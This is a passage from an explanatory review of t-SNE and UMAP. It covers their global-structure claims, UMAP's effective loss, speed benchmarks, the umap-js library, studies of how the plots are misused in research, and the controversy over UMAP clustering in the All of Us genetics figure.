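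They also tried both methods on 7,000 points around a slightly noisy circle. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a torn tangle. Both produced a circle when they started from an informative layout (PCA or spectral). Those layouts were already circles, so the methods preserved a good arrangement, but this isn't evidence that they can find one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, explain why t-SNE and UMAP often can't bring related groups back together once they have drifted apart. Both algorithms pull together only near neighbors, and their repulsion fades quickly with distance. Wang and colleagues call such methods "near-sighted". In a UMAP plot of the scanned digits in the MNIST dataset, dots 3 or more units apart had almost no effect on each other, and most pairs were at least that far apart. UMAP's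 results were substantially worse when it started from random positions, and changing its settings did not fix them.

A good starting layout isn't always enough, either. Wang and colleagues tested t-SNE and UMAP on a simple curve that was already two-dimensional, and both had trouble reproducing it from every starting layout tried at the usual scale. Even when they started from the correct answer, the curve could break up, because the forces between dots depend on the scale of the starting layout. Enlarging the correct answer 1,000 times preserved the curve, but only because the dots were then too far apart to move one another.

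Their own method, PaCMAP, adds a force between items that are only moderately close. For each item, it repeatedly draws six others at random and pairs the item with the second closest of the six. The items in each pair attract each other very strongly at first. This attraction weakens over the first 100 steps and stops after step 200. The remaining steps refine the local structure.

Wang and colleagues tested it on the article's mammoth, using 10,000 points. They drew random triplets of points and counted how often the plot kept the order of the distances within them. t-SNE scored 0.70, UMAP 0.82 and PaCMAP 0.87. This supports Coenen and Pearce's impression of the mammoth, although t-SNE's usual random start puts it at a disadvantage. On the scanned digits, the scores were nearly equal (0.60, 0.61 and 0.62).

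The article's claim therefore describes fairly well what the standard programs did in 2019, but its explanation doesn't hold up. UMAP's developers now make a narrower claim in the software's README, that UMAP often preserves "some aspects of global structure" better than "most implementations of t-SNE". This is compatible with Kobak and Linderman's results, since implementations differ in how they initialize the layout. However, the README doesn't discuss initialization and still cites UMAP's "solid theoretical foundations". The developers have kept working on the starting layout, and the current Python package includes a recursive method for producing one (umap-learn, *Source code for umap.umap_*).

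### What UMAP actually minimizes

The theory has a second problem, which comes from the sampling. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated what UMAP minimizes on average when it samples the repulsion. The attraction matches the published formula. The repulsion between two items should have a weight of $1 - u_{ij}$, which is 1 for almost every pair. Its actual weight is about

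$$g_{ij} = \frac{(D_i + D_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $D_i$ is the sum of an item's link weights (usually close to $\log_2 k$), $m$ is the number of random items per link and $n$ is the size of the dataset. For a dataset of roundworm cells, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the largest actual weight was 0.0043.

With so little repulsion, the plot no longer reproduces the weights in the graph. Taken by itself, each pair now has the lowest loss at a similarity of

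$$v_{ij}^* = \frac{u_{ij}}{u_{ij} + g_{ij}}$$

In the example with four neighbors, the weights were 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If the dataset has 70,000 items, $g_{ij}$ is about 0.00014 and all four target similarities are above 0.999, so UMAP treats the fourth neighbor as almost as close as the first. With only 100 items, $g_{ij}$ is 0.1 and the targets are 0.91, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, so some of the differences remain. A toy example may therefore be a poor guide to how UMAP treats a large dataset.

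Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by reversing the weights for the worm cells, so that the farthest neighbor on each list had the strongest link. The plot looked much the same and was, if anything, slightly better. They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, with the correct picture as the starting layout. UMAP squeezed the band into little more than a thin line. This result scored worse on the published formula than a layout with all the dots scattered far apart, so UMAP can't have been minimizing that formula.

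The weaker repulsion may well be a lucky accident. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that the published loss function produces too much repulsion in practice. Damrich and Hamprecht suspect that UMAP works well because the sampling roughly balances the total attraction and repulsion.

Coenen and Pearce's practical advice mostly still holds. They say the key to using UMAP is understanding the graph, and n_neighbors does decide which links exist. But the exact weights derived in the theory matter little in a large dataset. The ring also points to a gap in the five cautions, which leave out the 2016 warning about shapes. A thin strand in a UMAP plot may have been a broad band in the data.

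Strong attraction also makes clusters look more distinct. Kobak and Linderman note that UMAP produces denser clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them. They add that t-SNE produces very similar plots when its attractive forces are multiplied by a constant. The extra white space is therefore not evidence that the groups are more distinct in the data.

### Speed

UMAP was much faster than t-SNE in the article's timings. On the 70,000 scanned digits, UMAP took less than 3 minutes, compared with 45 for the t-SNE in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. On Fashion MNIST, in three dimensions, it took 4 minutes, compared with 27 for a t-SNE program that uses several processor cores. On the mammoth, UMAP took 51 seconds and t-SNE took 42 minutes 24 seconds.

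The mammoth figures don't compare t-SNE and UMAP at equivalent settings, because t-SNE ran at a perplexity of 500 and UMAP with an n_neighbors of 10. According to Wang and colleagues, most modern t-SNE programs consider three times as many neighbors as the perplexity. That makes 1,500 neighbors per point, or 150 times as many as UMAP used. Coenen and Pearce chose the high perplexity because lower values lost the mammoth's shape, but better starting positions for the points might have reduced the need for it.

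The other comparisons are also dated. In 2021 Kobak and Linderman called the belief that UMAP is much faster than t-SNE "outdated", because a newer program, FIt-SNE, makes two-dimensional t-SNE plots at least as quickly as UMAP makes its own. UMAP has also improved. Its README gives a time of 42 seconds for the scanned digits and recommends a separate package for running UMAP on graphics processors. The t-SNE time listed for comparison is still scikit-learn's 45 minutes.

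### The umap-js library

Coenen (2019) rewrote UMAP in JavaScript so that it could run inside a web page. The resulting library, umap-js, came out on February 21, 2019, according to DepScope's *umap-js* page. That was more than eight months before PAIR set up the article's repository. The library calculates $\rho_i$, $\sigma_i$ and the combined weights with the formulas above. A programmer can run the whole layout at once, receive a progress report after every step, or advance the layout one step at a time. The last two options let the programmer animate the dots and stop early.

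Coenen left out much of the Python version's extra functionality, including most of its distance functions. umap-js can use category labels to guide the layout, but support for numerical labels is only a to-do note in the code. The most important omission is the spectral start. Its eigenvector calculations are hard to port to JavaScript, so umap-js gives each coordinate a random starting value between -10 and 10. According to the package's npm page, the results are comparable for smaller datasets.

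The library has had 18 releases, most recently version 1.4.0 in June 2024. Snyk reported 17,681 weekly downloads in April 2025, and DepScope listed 57,211 in June 2026. The two sites may count differently, and automated installations inflate such figures, so it is hard to estimate how many people use the library. Documented uses include a notebook on Observable, a platform for data graphics, that redraws a plot after every fifth step, and a thesis project, listed by PkgStats, that adapted the library to make it faster.

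The article's opening figure uses umap-js, according to its caption, so its points start at random positions. With the settings shown, 100 points and an n_neighbors of 44, each point links to almost half of the others, so the starting positions probably matter little. They should matter more when a reader adds points or lowers n_neighbors, and some of the change on the screen will then come from a new random start.

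In the acknowledgments, Coenen and Pearce credit umap-js for the interactive UMAP projections without listing them. The mammoth plots may have come from the Python version, since Coenen and Pearce found them strikingly similar from run to run, as expected with spectral initialization. If so, the article's main evidence that UMAP better preserves global structure depends on spectral initialization, which its opening figure doesn't use.

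## Whether the warnings changed how plots are used

Researchers now cite both articles as standard guidance. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) call them "influential" and list them among the guidelines for using the two methods properly. The potential audience is large, since the original t-SNE paper alone had more than 45,000 citations on Google Scholar by June 2024 (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*). It is much less clear that the articles changed how people use the plots, and both research groups found that misreadings are still common.

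### Tools built around the warnings

The clearest case of direct influence is t-viSNE, an interactive tool for inspecting t-SNE plots. In their paper on the tool, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) list the pitfalls from the 2016 article and ask how an analyst can avoid them with real data, whose true arrangement is unknown.

The tool therefore shows information that is normally lost once t-SNE has finished. One view shows how dense the data were around each dot, which the plot hides. Another shows how much of the cost $C$ remains at each dot, so the analyst can see which parts of the layout fit badly. The analyst can also draw a line along a shape, and the tool calculates how strongly each original variable rises or falls along it. Its designers say t-viSNE addresses four of the six pitfalls and part of a fifth, the one about settings. They left the sixth, that random noise can appear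 to form clusters, for future work.

Ptolemy, a more recent system, is harder to trace back to the articles. *PTOLEMY* (Wootton, Bromley and Setlur, 2026) turns an analyst's work on a dataset into a UMAP map with one dot per analysis, and ranks the ways of reading this map by how far a user can trust them. Closeness and cluster membership rank highest. Large distances are a weak cue. Two dots far apart represent unrelated analyses, but a gap twice as wide doesn't mean they are twice as unrelated. Empty regions are unreliable, and absolute position has no meaning.

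This is close to Coenen and Pearce's advice, but Wootton and colleagues cite neither article, and their ranking appears in the paper, not on the user's screen. The cautions may have become common knowledge. They may also have come from UMAP's developers, whose original paper has its own warnings. An April 2024 Topos Institute blog post, also called *Understanding UMAP*, lists several of that paper's warnings, including that UMAP can find structure in noise and may not be the best choice when global structure matters most.

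Designers who know the warnings can still build tools that go against them. One Ptolemy feature draws a boundary around a group of related dots on the map and prompts the analyst when a new dot greatly enlarges the enclosed area. The feature treats a long distance as a real change of subject, although its designers rank long distances as a weak cue. The analyst can dismiss the prompt, so a false alarm does little harm.

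### A review of 136 papers

The best evidence on practice comes from visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. Jeon and colleagues searched its main journals and conferences for papers published since 2008. They found 312 and kept 136 that applied an existing dimensionality reduction method. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31. The only other methods to appear more than 20 times were PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), an older technique designed to preserve all pairwise distances.

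Two coders then recorded what each paper's plots were for. In three of the seven tasks they identified, the analyst is trying to find neighbors, outliers or clusters. In the other four, the analyst is measuring the distance between points, the distance between clusters, the density of clusters, or the separation of labeled classes. Jeon and colleagues concluded from earlier research that t-SNE and UMAP suit the finding tasks, while PCA and MDS suit the measuring tasks. They counted any other pairing as misuse. By this standard, an analyst can correctly use a t-SNE plot to pick out a clump and examine its members, but misuses the plot by deciding that two clumps are similar because they are close together.

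Part of the support for this division comes from a user study, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia and colleagues, 2021). According to Jeon and colleagues, participants identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared distances between clusters more accurately with PCA. t-SNE and UMAP were also less effective for comparing densities. The study is useful because it measures how well people read plots, whereas most benchmarks score only the layout.

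The result for outliers may not hold for every dataset. In Bergam and colleagues' financial records, t-SNE hid frauds, but the review would still count a paper that used t-SNE to look for such frauds as correct use.

Most papers used a suitable method for the finding tasks. A much smaller share did so for the measuring tasks, largely because researchers used t-SNE and UMAP for those as well. t-SNE accounted for the most misuse, and UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use.

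Jeon and colleagues also found no specific reason for the choice of method in 44 percent of the papers. Nearly all the papers left out settings such as perplexity, so readers could not check whether the plots depended on them. This omission seems to conflict with the first warning in both articles, that these settings matter.

Some of the stated reasons were wrong. Researchers often cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure, although the same paper advises caution on that point. One paper described t-SNE as stable because its optimization is non-convex, but non-convexity is why different random starts can produce different plots.

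Jeon and colleagues then repeated the analysis without papers published before 2016, and again without those published before 2019. The pattern was similar both times, and they conclude that misuse persists despite the two articles.

### What the persistence does not prove

Misuse can persist even if the articles helped. It might have been worse without them, but there is no comparison group to test this. The number of users also grew quickly in these years, so newcomers who had never seen either article could have kept the overall rate of misuse the same even as readers of the articles became more careful. Comparing papers that cite the articles with similar papers that don't would be more informative, although careful researchers may be more likely to cite them.

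The date cutoffs are also a weaker test than they appear. UMAP dates from 2018, after the t-SNE article, so removing papers from before 2016 leaves all 31 UMAP papers in the sample.

A second problem is that the coders judged whether the method suited the task, not whether anyone reached a wrong conclusion. The review could count comparing two clusters in a t-SNE plot as misuse even if the researcher then confirmed the difference in the original data. It could also count finding a false cluster as correct use, because it approves t-SNE and UMAP for finding clusters. The coding therefore covers the warnings about cluster sizes and distances fairly well, but not the one about clusters in random noise.

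About half of the papers that used PCA or MDS also counted as misuse. Jeon and colleagues see this as a sign that the problem is a general lack of knowledge about dimensionality reduction. But some errors are more serious than others. An analyst who looks for clusters in a PCA plot may miss some that overlap, while one who measures gaps in a t-SNE plot may report a difference that isn't there.

The coding required some judgment. The two coders' agreement was initially 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then resolved their differences in three rounds of discussion.

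### What practitioners and experts told the researchers

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use these methods, six from visual analytics and six from other fields. Eight had tuned the settings by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did.

Both articles encourage readers to try several settings to see which features of a plot persist, but this advice can be misapplied. Someone who tries ten perplexities and publishes the prettiest result has followed only half of it, and may end up with a more misleading plot than the default would have given. The articles' sliders may slightly encourage this habit. In the demonstrations, readers know the right answer and can stop when the plot matches it. Analysts working with real data don't have that answer, so they can only aim for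 what they hope to see.

The interviews also suggest that many people choose a method for social reasons, and so may see no need to read an explainer. Five participants followed colleagues' recommendations, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers would criticize a less familiar method. Two asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

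Jeon and colleagues then asked eight experts on dimensionality reduction why earlier efforts had failed. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but this adds little to the review, because the researchers had recruited people who had written papers about the problem, showed them the findings first, and asked why misuse persists "despite the large body of literature" against it.

The experts' explanations are more useful. Five blamed the convenience of the t-SNE and UMAP libraries, since other methods are harder to find and run. Two suggested people are naturally drawn to plots with clearly separated clusters. Two said survey papers are too difficult for beginners. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the limited effect of these two articles, because Wattenberg, Coenen and their colleagues wrote for beginners and let them learn by moving a slider.

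### Outside visual analytics

Visualization researchers should know more about these methods than most users do, so Jeon and colleagues suspect that misuse is even more common in other fields. Cashman and colleagues searched for papers published from 2013 to 2023 that cited any of 78 papers introducing dimensionality reduction methods. They found 21,249 outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the most cited methods overall, but UMAP was among the top three only in biology and medicine.

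These numbers measure popularity, not misuse. Cashman and colleagues read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They report that misinterpretation and inappropriate use were common, especially when researchers interpreted plots by eye. They also found that researchers in these fields used linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Much of the misuse in science may therefore involve methods that neither Google article set out to explain.

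The two reviews reach similar conclusions. They are not fully independent, because Hyeon Jeon co-wrote both, but they cover different fields and use different samples.

### The genetics figure

The best-known misreading of a UMAP plot came from human genetics. In February 2024, researchers from All of Us, a large US health study, published an analysis of nearly 250,000 people's genomes in *Nature*. One figure was a UMAP plot with each person's dot colored by self-reported race or ethnicity, and the colors formed distinct clusters.

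Geneticists objected to the figure within days. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024), a blog post, quotes Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who wrote that the distinctness of the clusters was "an artefact/feature of UMAP". *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) reported Birney's worry that many people would take such figures as proof that race closely follows genetics. Alexander Bick, one of the paper's authors, admitted that the figure "fell short of our intended goal for this paper" but defended the analysis.

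By April, a UMAP figure was circulating online as support for the idea of "genetic racial groups", according to the Topos Institute post. The post doesn't identify the figure, but it refers readers to an analysis by the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who had written about the All of Us plot. The figure is very likely that plot, but it is unclear how far it spread.

Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, reproduced the effect with a public genetic dataset. The sample included African Americans, Puerto Ricans, two European groups and Yoruba people from Nigeria. UMAP placed most of the African Americans in one cluster and most of the Puerto Ricans in another, but it placed some members of each group in the other's cluster. A reader might conclude that those members had misreported their identity.

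PCA arranged the same data differently. Its first axis separated the European and West African samples, and the African Americans and Puerto Ricans were spread out between them. African Americans were closer to the West African end on average, but there was no clear gap between the two American groups. This fits the varying mixtures of ancestry among people in both groups. Irizarry suggests that UMAP had exaggerated the separation.

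A 2025 study of All of Us data also found gradients of genetic variation instead of distinct clusters, according to Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*. Most of the variation was within racial and ethnic groups, not between them.

Someone who had read Coenen and Pearce would know not to measure the gaps in the All of Us figure, but might not question whether the gaps existed in the data. Both articles show false clusters in noise, but neither demonstrates that a plot can show overlapping groups as separate clusters, as Liu and colleagues later did for t-SNE with the leave-one-out map.

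However, a different method might not have prevented the abuse. UMAP made a misleading picture easier to produce in this case, but far-right internet users have been turning PCA plots of human genetic data into memes for years. A plot's apparent clusters also depend on which populations the researchers sampled.

### Three responses

Irizarry recommends keeping UMAP plots out of scientific papers. Authors rarely explain how the algorithm produced the coordinates, so readers can't tell what a gap or a curve represents. With PCA, they can check the weight of each genetic variant. Irizarry still considers UMAP powerful for exploration and shows that it separates 5,000 scanned digits into roughly the right ten groups.

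In February 2025, Irizarry reran the post's code after comments from the bioinformatician Nikolay Oskolkov, this time making sure that the software treated its input as distances. The conclusion stayed the same, but the correction shows that even a critic who knows the method well can have trouble getting its settings right.

Chari and Pachter (2023) go further in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, arguing that reducing gene activity data to two dimensions distorts the data so badly that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration. They found little theory or evidence that t-SNE and UMAP preserve the structure they are supposed to. In the blog post on the All of Us figure, Pachter wrote that there is "no understanding" of what UMAP does or why. That is too strong, because Damrich and Hamprecht had already worked out what UMAP minimizes on average.

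Lause, Berens and Kobak defended the plots in a 2024 reply, *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room*. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve the distances in the data, but object that Chari and Pachter chose poor measures of quality. The plots contain useful biological information when judged by whether cells keep their neighbors and stay with others of their type.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what the algorithms do than about what a plot is for. Distorted distances may be acceptable if a biologist wants a quick view of which cells resemble one another, but not if the biologist wants to know how closely two cell types are related. The kind of data matters too. *Is UMAP accurate?* (Oskolkov, 2025) discusses single-cell biology and population genetics separately, which seems sensible. Many cells belong to fairly distinct types, so a gap between clusters often reflects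 a real difference, while human ancestry varies much more gradually.

Lause and colleagues have the better case on exploration, since their measures match what the algorithms try to preserve. Irizarry's rule about publication doesn't conflict with their case, and it would have kept the All of Us figure out of *Nature*. But exploration and publication are not easy to separate. Cashman and colleagues found that researchers often use the same kind of plot both to generate ideas and to confirm them.

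A third option is to build checks into the software so that users don't have to read an article first. t-viSNE is an early example, and methods such as densMAP correct one distortion directly. Jeon and colleagues propose assistants that estimate how much a user knows and warn them when a setting looks wrong. They also recommend marking badly placed dots, but advise against automating everything, because users who never make a choice may not learn enough to recognize a bad plot.

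This approach would reach people who never look for guidance, but there is little evidence so far that it changes practice. Jeon and colleagues note that libraries already exist for alternative methods, quality scores and automatic tuning. But few analysts use these tools, and most of the experts they interviewed said the tools are hard to find.
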